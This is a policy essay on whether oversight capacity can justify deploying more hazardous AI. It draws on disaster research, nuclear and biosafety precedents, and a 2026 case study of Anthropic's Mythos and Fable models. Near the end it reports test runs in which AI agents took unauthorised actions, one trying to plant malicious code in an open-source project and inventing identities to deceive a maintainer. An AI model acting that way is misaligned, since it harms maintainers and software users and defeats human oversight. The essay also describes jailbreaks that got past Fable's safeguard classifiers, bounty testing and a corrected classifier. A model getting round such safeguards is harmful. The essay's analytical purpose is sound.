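Figures on actual attacks are more informative but easy to misread. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

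If the share of flaws that were exploited stayed at 1.4 per cent while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too, since 1.4 per cent of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400. Harm did not necessarily double, because one flaw in a common program can affect thousands of organisations, while another may affect a single small company. Investigators may also discover some attacks months later, which would raise the figure for 2026.

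The Glasswing figures look better. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws it traced to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent. The rate may be low because defenders found these flaws first. But two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and many of the records are recent.

These figures show that one technology can change the number of known flaws, the speed of repair and the amount of work waiting for defenders, all within a few months. An assessor who enters last year's capacity into the formula beside this year's model is therefore likely to get an answer that is too high or too low. The figures do not show whether AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. That would require data on losses from attacks and an estimate of what the losses would have been without AI.

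### The developer's double role

A government that overrates its flood defences may be slow to improve them, but its mistake doesn't affect how much rain falls. An AI developer, by contrast, decides how capable a model to build and whether to release it, and often also assesses society's capacity to cope with it. Under the offset claim, a higher estimate of capacity would let the developer release a more hazardous and perhaps more profitable model. The developer therefore has a reason to estimate capacity generously, even if everyone involved is honest.

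Something similar happened in New Orleans, where the economic case for the levees counted the development they would encourage as a benefit. But the engineers had no control over the size of hurricanes, so a closer comparison for AI is a chemical company that decides how much hazardous material to store and also grades the local fire service.

Glasswing illustrates how much severity ratings can depend on who assigns them. Anthropic's model finds the flaws and gives each a first severity rating, security firms working with Anthropic check some of them, and Anthropic publishes the totals. Garrity compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers may have underrated some flaws, and VulnCheck, which sells information about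 software flaws, has its own commercial interests. Even so, a gap that large would greatly affect any estimate of how much danger the project had removed if the estimate relied on these ratings.

Anthropic counts 94 per cent of reviewed findings as real, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The figure is a fair measure of how often the model is right, but it overstates how much useful repair work the findings will lead to. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide.

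Anthropic has made some of this possible to check by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the details. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates. Garrity could question the figures only because Anthropic had published the ledger. For a capacity that leaves no public record, such as how quickly a company's own staff would notice a misbehaving model, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's word unless the developer let them test the system.

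## Whose capacity counts, and who bears the remaining risk?

Even an accurate estimate of a society's capacity can hide large differences between people, because it is usually a total or an average. An engineer assessing a flood wall mainly needs to know how high the water may rise and whether the wall will hold. Vulnerability researchers also ask who lives behind the wall, how they came to live there and what they would have left after a flood. These questions matter for the offset claim because the people who benefit from a more hazardous AI model may not be the ones who bear its residual risk.

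### How people come to live in danger

Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues explain disasters with the pressure-and-release model, which traces vulnerability through three stages. Root causes are the long-standing political and economic arrangements that determine who has land, money and power. Dynamic pressures, such as rapid urban growth or a lack of local investment, turn root causes into unsafe conditions, such as a flimsy house on a riverbank. A disaster happens when a hazard strikes people who live in those conditions. *The dialectics of disaster* describes the model's image of a nutcracker, which squeezes people between their vulnerability and the hazard. "Release" means easing the pressure by reducing vulnerability.

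About 300 mm of rain fell in 24 hours during the April 2022 floods in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. Theron and Smith (2026), in *Emergency preparedness and disaster management for primary health care in Africa*, report 544 deaths and about 42,000 people forced from their homes. *An analysis of the vulnerability of informal and formal households* gives a lower figure of 435 deaths, even though it includes a second province.

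In Durban, the province's largest city, the root causes go back well over a century. According to *Social movements and the struggle for shelter*, planners began creating separate zones for different racial groups as early as the 1880s, and from the 1950s the government used the Group Areas Act to remove African and Indian residents by force. By 1984, about a million people were living in shacks in and around the city.

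Migration and urban growth have since acted as dynamic pressures, enlarging these settlements. *Change in emotional distress, anxiety, depression and PTSD* describes the resulting unsafe conditions. Many homes are made of metal sheets and reused wood and commonly stand near rivers, below flood lines or at the foot of steep hills. The rain caused widespread landslides as well as floods.

*Flood vulnerability in township informal settlements* (Gcabashe and Pillay, 2026) describes how migration, housing backlogs and spatial inequality have pushed people onto unsafe land in South African cities generally, not only in Durban. This kind of history explains why so many people were in the water's path, but we cannot tell from it how many deaths each stage caused.

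Hammer, Brainard and colleagues (2019), in *(Re-)conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health emergency response*, point out that the model concentrates on vulnerability and gives little priority to reducing the hazard. That makes sense when the hazard is rain, but it is a limitation for AI because a developer can make its system less hazardous in weeks or months, whereas root causes such as Durban's may take generations to undo.

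### What makes a household vulnerable

Terry Cannon, who helped develop the pressure-and-release model, later divided vulnerability into five components. The table lists them as given in *Reducing People's Vulnerability to Natural Hazards* (Cannon, 2008) and applies each to a family that loses its savings to criminals who used AI to imitate a relative's voice.

| Component | What it covers | In the case of the scam |
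|---|---|---|
| Livelihood | Income and assets, and how well they survive a shock | Can the family still earn a living? |
| Wellbeing | Nutrition, physical and mental health, and security | Was anyone already ill or under severe stress? |
| Self-protection | Precautions the household can afford and is willing to take | Did anyone call the relative back before paying? |
| Social protection | Help and safeguards from government or other organisations | Will the bank refund the money? |
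| Governance | Who holds power, and how they distribute assets and protection | Does the law require a refund, and will anyone enforce it? |

These components affect one another. A good livelihood pays for food, health care and a safer house, and governance influences both livelihoods and social protection, so money alone may not be enough. In Mumbai, for example, some slum dwellers may be afraid to flood-proof their homes because they would lose the money they spent if the authorities evicted them. Other problems have cheap solutions. People in Vietnam who lost their personal documents in floods found it harder to get relief and new jobs, so the Red Cross gave out waterproof containers.

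Cannon also warns against romanticising resilience, which outsiders tend to notice only after a disaster. He writes of survivors, "Of course they have been resilient: that is why they are still there." Others may have died, and the survivors may have ended up worse off than before. He thinks the aim should be to create conditions in which people don't have to cope at all.

von Meding and Chmutina (2023), in *From Labelling Weakness to Liberatory Praxis*, take this further. They argue that when people accept the role of survivor, and perhaps support from the state, it can become harder for them to challenge the conditions they had to struggle against. This is a political argument without data on how often it happens, but the same problem could easily arise with AI. If a hospital keeps treating patients on paper for three weeks after a cyberattack, a developer could cite this as proof of society's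 capacity. The nurses who worked double shifts might see it as a reason to prevent the next attack.

Capacity can also move from one group to another without changing the total. Cannon asks whether one group's strong livelihoods may partly cause another's weak ones. Similarly, if a bank hires a public hospital's only security engineer, the country has as many engineers as before, but the hospital's patients are less safe.

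### Global models and local capacity

Capacity can differ much more between countries than between a bank and a hospital. Incident teams, courts and hospitals mostly serve one country, while a developer can offer the same model almost everywhere. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety measures. If it can, people can produce those images wherever they can get the model.

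*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and territories and the European Union. None of them hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so each must govern models built elsewhere by companies it "cannot license or tax".

The mapping covers four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. The EU had binding rules in all four. South Africa had no rules in any, and had withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Half of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding rules of their own. Eight had no duty to report serious incidents, and France and Germany had such a duty only through EU law. Eleven had an official body to test AI models, but only the EU's had the power to act on the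 results.

A developer can have different duties for the same model in different places. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations would normally have extra duties in the EU but not in Korea.

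Rules are only a rough guide to capacity, however. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that people there understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". South Africa, by contrast, has had a disaster management law since 2002, but according to Theron and Smith, a review after the 2022 floods found that the country still had difficulty putting the law into practice and getting agencies to work together. Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether regulators have enough staff, money or technical skill, and their sample leaves out the world's poorest countries. Their results are good evidence that legal powers are unequal, but practical capacity could be more or less unequal than that.

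### Two countries, one release

Suppose country A has 90 million people and contains 95 per cent of cyberattacks before they do serious harm. Country B has 10 million people and contains 40 per cent. Each has 5 attacks per million people a year, and a new AI model would raise that to 10. Both countries accept up to 4 successful attacks per million people a year.

| Successful attacks per million people a year | Country A | Country B | Average |
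|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.25 | 3 | 0.53 |
| After a release in both countries | 0.5 | 6 | 1.05 |

After the release, the average is about a quarter of the acceptable level, but country B is 50 per cent above that level. Country B has a tenth of the people but 60 of the 105 successful attacks. Even if country B could not contain any attacks, the average would be only 1.45, which is still acceptable.

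The same calculation applies within a country. If B were a poor region of A, national figures would look just as reassuring.

### Three ways to decide

If the developer judges by the average, it releases the model in both countries. This is the easiest rule to apply, because it needs only totals. It may also be fair when losses are modest and those who gain from the model compensate those who lose, for example through a fund that pays for repairs in country B. But no fund can compensate somebody who dies because an attack closed a hospital. Without compensation, country B bears most of the harm so that both countries can benefit.

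If the developer judges by the least protected country, it has to wait until its safeguards cut attacks from 10 to about 6.7 per million, or until country B can contain 60 per cent of them. Either change would bring B's risk down to 4 per million. This rule makes most sense for irreversible harm and for open-weight models, because the developer cannot stop copies of such models from crossing borders. The drawback is that 90 million people in country A go without the model because of conditions in another country.

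The rule also depends on how finely the developer divides people into groups. Country B may contain a district with no technicians, and that district may contain a clinic with no backups. Almost any useful technology would fail if judged by the protection available to the least protected person in the world. The rule can work only if someone sets a sensible minimum size for a group or defines a basic level of protection that everyone should have.

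As a compromise, a developer could release the model in country A while country B builds up its defences. This can work when the developer runs the model on its own servers and the harm mostly happens where people use it. A medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a poorly tested language is a good candidate for this kind of restriction.

It works much less well for cyberattacks, because a criminal in country A can attack a hospital in country B. If all the extra attacks on B came from abroad, B would still have 6 successful attacks per million and would get none of the benefits. To bring B down to 4, the restriction would have to prevent two-thirds of the extra attacks.

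Developers might prefer to release a safer version in country B rather than withhold the model. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how practical it is to vary a model by market. In the first, a company can cheaply sell the same model everywhere and change only the documentation. In the second, safety measures built into a model are expensive to customise, so companies may apply the strictest market's measures everywhere. If the second view is right, strong rules in one large market could also protect people in country B, even though they had no say in those rules.

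### The case for access

Withholding AI from countries with little capacity can do harm too. Much of the AI policy that Schwab and colleagues came across aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, including computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. They note that many governments find this more pressing than reducing risk.

AI may also raise capacity most where it is scarcest. A hospital in country B with one overworked technician could use a model to find an intruder or restore its records. If access to the model raised the share of attacks that B contains from 40 to 60 per cent, its successful attacks would fall from 6 to 4 per million. Containing 70 per cent would return B to its level before the release, 3 per million, and containing 80 per cent would make it safer than before the release. Country A would gain less, because halving the share of attacks it fails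 to contain would prevent only 0.25 successful attacks per million, compared with 3 if B did the same.

A restriction could therefore backfire. If attackers can reach country B from abroad while its defenders cannot use the model, B faces the larger hazard without the model's help in defending against it.

But the size of the gain in capacity is uncertain. In Anthropic's Glasswing project, AI found software flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. A country with few engineers might have an even longer backlog. A model also cannot supply everything on Cannon's list. For example, it may help a family recognise a scam, but it can't make a bank refund the money.

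Outsiders often misjudge what people at risk want, which matters for who should decide. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts because they would have been far from their work. On one Caribbean island, households had little interest in hurricane-proof roofs when their kitchens were unhealthy and inconvenient every day. Cannon reports that the Red Cross decided to help with both the roofs and the kitchens. A government might accept some risk of cyberattacks in return for better medical care, and a foreign developer should be slow to overrule it.

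But such choices are not always free. Wisner and colleagues point out that a slum dweller on a hillside has far less choice about living there than an executive who moves to a canyon for the view. A government that accepts a hazardous model because it has no other way to staff its clinics also has little choice. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose binding duties on AI developers, which suggests at least some governments want protection along with access. None had passed by the end of July 2026.

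Better evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could give some hospitals in a low-capacity country an AI security tool, leave similar hospitals without it for a time, and compare how quickly each group contained attacks. If the tool made little difference, the argument that access builds capacity would be much weaker. Investigators could also trace where attacks on such countries come from, to see whether restricting access by country would prevent many of them.

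It would also help to know how much harm AI is already doing in each country and to whom, but the reporting systems are poor. Some countries have no duty to report, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample whose job is to combine reports across AI models and companies. If several models harmed the same group of people, each company might see only a few scattered incidents.

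## What would a case for deploying more hazardous AI have to show?

Nuclear power, laboratory biology and chemical manufacturing have long had rules about how much danger an operator may create and what protection it needs first. The three industries treat emergency capacity differently, but none accepts good emergency services as sufficient reason to run a more dangerous facility. Their rules suggest what an AI developer would have to prove before using oversight capacity to justify a more hazardous model.

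### Emergency response as the last level

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards for nuclear power. Its *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sorts a plant's protections into five levels, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. The agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
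|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Wide safety margins and careful construction |
| 2 | Detect faults and return the plant to normal | Automatic control systems |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit any release | Filtered vents, improvised water supplies |
| 5 | Protect the public after a release | Shelter, evacuation, food controls |

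Prevention comes first because a plant usually performs worse once it departs from normal conditions, which makes later measures less predictable. Evacuation comes last, but authorities must plan for it even if they expect the other levels to work, and they must test the plans before the reactor starts operating.

The IAEA comes close to saying that good evacuation plans cannot justify a weak reactor. It states that having several levels of defence does not justify running a plant without one of them, and that accident management, at level 4, "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies". It has no equally explicit sentence about level 5, which includes evacuation. But evacuation would be a strange exception, since it deals with radioactive material that has already escaped. The IAEA does accept the reverse trade-off, in that it expects better reactors to need less off-site response, although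 authorities must still maintain some.

Independent levels of protection also make safety easier to prove. Suppose a plant's protections must fail in no more than one in a million emergencies. Three independent levels that each fail once in 100 emergencies would achieve this, and engineers can check each level with a few hundred tests. If the plant had only one level, nobody could run enough tests to confirm that it failed only once in a million emergencies. A developer that drops one level because another is strong therefore makes its case harder to check.

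### The Shoreham reactor

A dispute at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, shows what can happen when emergency response is a condition of operating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required an evacuation plan and an exercise to test it before licensing a reactor, as Roberts (1986) explained to a White House colleague in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*. Local officials normally took part.

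Suffolk County refused, telling the NRC in 1983 that the necessary emergency preparedness "does not and will not exist" and asking it to end the case. According to *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*, the county and the state argued that Long Island's geography made an emergency plan impossible to carry out. The plant's supporters accused them of exploiting the rule to block an unpopular project.

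The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant in 1984, ten years late (Los Angeles Times, *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*). The reactor ran at 5 per cent power but never operated commercially (American Nuclear Society, *Showdown at Shoreham*). The NRC eventually dropped its rule that state and local governments had to take part in the planning. It issued an operating licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for a dollar. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, puts the construction cost at more than $5 billion.

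The evacuation rule therefore delayed Shoreham for years but did not formally stop it. Richard Kessel, who later ran Long Island's public power authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated if the state had not made that deal. Throughout the dispute, an evacuation plan was a condition for running the reactor as designed, and even a perfect plan would not have entitled the company to run a less safe one. The case also shows a drawback of such conditions, because anyone whose cooperation is essential gets a veto and may use it for unrelated reasons.

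### Stronger laboratories for deadlier organisms

Biology offers a better precedent for the claim that stronger oversight can offset a greater hazard. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, scientists who study viruses such as Ebola wear suits with their own air supply or use sealed cabinets, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building. An institute that builds a level 4 laboratory is permitted to do far more dangerous work than it could before.

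Nearly all of this protection is containment, a form of prevention that stops the organism from getting out. Adding hospital beds to a city would not qualify its labs for Ebola research. Response does count a little, since US guidelines classify organisms by risk partly according to whether a vaccine or treatment exists. But a drug for a particular bacterium is much more specific than a society's general ability to cope.

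Containment can also fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby.

The closest AI equivalent of a virus laboratory is a developer that keeps a dangerous model on secure computers and lets a few vetted people use it. A public release with filters is a weaker match because it lets millions of strangers try to get past the filters, and a laboratory gives the public no such access to its virus.

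### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers might ask the warehouse owner whether the business needs to store so much of the chemical. In process safety, the field that deals with fires, explosions and leaks at industrial plants, engineers prefer removing a hazard to managing it. The British engineer Trevor Kletz summed this up in 1978 as "what you don't have, can't leak".

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical as a step in producing pesticide and kept tonnes of it in tanks. Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. Several of the plant's safety systems were not working that night, but a much smaller stock would have limited the leak even without them.

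An AI developer can sometimes reduce the hazard itself, for example by leaving the most dangerous virology papers out of a model's training data. This is harder when the dangerous ability comes from a useful one. Anthropic attributes the hacking skills of its Mythos model to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so removing them might ruin it as a programming tool. A developer should at least have to explain why it cannot reduce the hazard before asking society to cope with it.

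### Eight tests

These precedents and the disaster research suggest eight tests for a developer that cites oversight capacity as a reason to release a more hazardous model. A developer that passed all eight would still need an accepted limit on risk and a benefit that justifies bringing the risk closer to that limit.

| Test | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| The capacity fits the specific harm | A description of each step from the model's ability to the harm, and who or what would interrupt it |
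| Responders have practised at the new scale | Results of an exercise as large as the harm the release could cause, including what went wrong |
| It acts in time | Measured times for detection, decision and action that add up to less than the time until harm |
| It does not share causes of failure with the hazard | Tests of how often the layers fail together, and of whether responders can work without the model |
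| It exists before deployment | Staff, tools and legal powers in place on the day of release |
| It holds for the least protected | Separate results for the weakest countries, regions and institutions, with a minimum everyone must reach |
| The developer can reverse the deployment | A stated trigger, a rehearsed shutdown, and users who can manage without the model |
| Someone else judges | A reviewer with full access, the power to refuse and no financial stake |

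Suppose a developer expects its model to raise the number of hospitals that a typical wave of cyberattacks disables from 10 to 20. A drill with 10 hospitals would be weak evidence that incident teams could cope. The teams would have to practise with 20 hospitals at once, and also for a rarer wave several times larger. These drills would have to include small rural hospitals and be run with the developer's model switched off. If the teams took nine hours to restore emergency care and patients could safely wait only six, the case for deployment would fail, however many staff the teams had.

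The developer should have to pass each test separately, because a single missing capability can make a response fail. The tests should also be stricter when the possible harm is more severe and harder to undo, so a model that might double the number of fake restaurant reviews would not need a national exercise.

An open-weight model, which nobody can recall, fails the reversibility test outright, so its developer could not rely on capacity that may later weaken.

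### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a useful case for trying out these tests, because the company explained much of its reasoning and a government intervened soon after the launch. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected defenders could use it, initially about 50 organisations. Anthropic said it would release such models generally only once it had better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

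Outside evidence supported the view that the hazard had grown. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the UK government's tests found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in developing ways to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on looking for them. It concluded that wide access to these abilities would probably require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

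On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations were joining the project and said a general release would need highly robust safeguards that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed between the company finding no existing safeguards sufficient and releasing a public version.

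The two June statements are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had hoped for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then settled for strong ones that also blocked many harmless requests, which could have allowed an earlier launch. Even so, readers of the first statement would not have expected the safeguards to be ready in seven days.

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If they flag a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, remained available only to selected organisations.

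On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases.

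In the table, "unknown" means that Anthropic's announcements and the outside reports do not settle the matter.

| Test | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fits the specific harm | Met for misuse, unknown for harmful actions by the model itself |
| Practised at the new scale | Partly met for safeguards, unknown for response |
| Acts in time | Met for requests the classifiers catch, unknown for the rest |
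| No shared causes of failure | Unknown |
| Exists before deployment | Met for safeguards, unmet for software repair |
| Holds for the least protected | Unknown |
| Reversible | Met for access to the model |
| Someone else judges | Partly met |

Reversibility has the clearest evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown that day. By the next day it had shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. But Anthropic was following a legal order that it thought mistaken, so this is weak evidence that a developer would withdraw a popular model voluntarily. A shutdown also cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

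The safeguards had plenty of testing, but not at the scale of the release. Outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If just one in 100,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, that would total 1,000 hours, about as much as the bounty programme. Skilled testers achieve more in an hour than most users do, but criminals can keep trying for months.

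Amazon's discovery was probably less serious than the government's reaction suggests. Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. At launch, Anthropic had predicted that people would find some jailbreaks. It planned to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the serious ones before anyone used them widely.

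That plan depends on detecting attacks quickly. The classifiers can stop a request before the main model answers, but an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests may only become visible later. Anthropic keeps records of all use for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. Its announcements give no figures for how long it takes to find them, or for how often an attack gets past all three safeguards (the classifiers, the model's own training and the later review). On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic was still creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

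Capacity outside the company was much further behind. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May had no known patch. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools, but about 200 organisations were in the programme that offered them.

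The developer's safeguards have an advantage over local response for poorly protected places, because the same classifiers protect a rural clinic and a large bank. If the classifiers fail, the clinic is in much greater danger than the bank. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most countries had no participant in that group. Fable's launch announcement does not assess how well different countries could cope.

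The classifiers also deal mainly with people who misuse the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes a different problem that the AI Security Institute found during cyber tests. The models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, so the results provide little evidence of how often Fable would do this in ordinary use. But they show a risk that a filter on users' requests might miss.

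### Who judged the release?

Several outsiders, including the US government and the UK institute, examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the decision to release it was Anthropic's. After the suspension, US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing is better than a developer's word alone, but it falls short of nuclear practice, in which a regulator sets the safety objectives and independently reviews the operator's case.

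Outside testing has also remained largely at the company's discretion. Anthropic promised in June to give the US government earlier access to important new models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company released the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again limiting Mythos to vetted partners. According to a Financial Times report cited by Ticong, Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before that release. Testing after release can still find problems, but not in time to change the safeguards before launch.

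The June order illustrates the opposite problem. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the legal process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Without a published standard, an outside judge could stop a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and a developer would not know what evidence to bring.

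These results do not show that releasing Fable was a mistake. Anthropic argued that its safeguards reduced Fable's risks to about those of models already in use, not that society could cope with a more dangerous model. Its argument resembles the reasoning behind biosafety levels. If the safeguards hold, the gaps in outside capacity matter much less. But Anthropic also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and a developer that expects its containment to fail needs good evidence about what would happen afterward.

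### Benefits forgone

Tests this demanding could block models that would do far more good than harm. Fable's benefits are substantial. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model had updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Every month of delay postpones such benefits, and delaying a model that speeds up medical research could lead to deaths it would have helped prevent. Shoreham is also a warning, because New York's electricity customers got almost nothing from the $5 billion reactor.

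Anthropic made a version of this objection in June, warning that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a fair criticism of a rule that demands perfect safeguards, but the eight tests would allow some jailbreaks as long as the remaining layers could stop serious harm in time.

A developer can also get many of the benefits without passing all eight. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws while the public had no access to Mythos. Later, Fable gave ordinary users nearly all of the model's abilities in more than 95 per cent of sessions. Biologists lost the most because the classifiers blocked so much of their legitimate work. Anthropic planned to give some of them access through a separate programme. With staged access like this, fewer benefits are lost to caution, though some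 still are.

Some beneficial models would still come out later than they should. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. One reasonable response is to demand the most evidence where a mistake would be irreversible and accept more uncertainty where a developer can quickly correct it. Giving the outside judge a deadline would also help, so that nobody could block a release by refusing to decide.

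### Rivals who will deploy anyway

The other common objection is that restraint achieves little if competitors release equivalent models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, a developer that waits for society to pass every test may lose customers to a less careful rival without reducing the hazard much.

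This argument is stronger when rivals are close behind. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, compared with about seven for Mythos Preview. With a gap of several months, defenders who have the tools and staff can repair many important systems, so the leading developer has only a weak reason to skip the tests.

Competition is a stronger argument against relying on each company's conscience. Mengesha and colleagues observe that, without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint. A rule that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. In its June post on redeploying Fable, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

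Such a rule would not bind a developer in another country that publishes an open-weight model. If a company cited that model as a reason to release its own, it would be arguing about marginal risk rather than capacity. It could support the argument by testing both models on the same tasks, as Anthropic did with Amazon's jailbreak.
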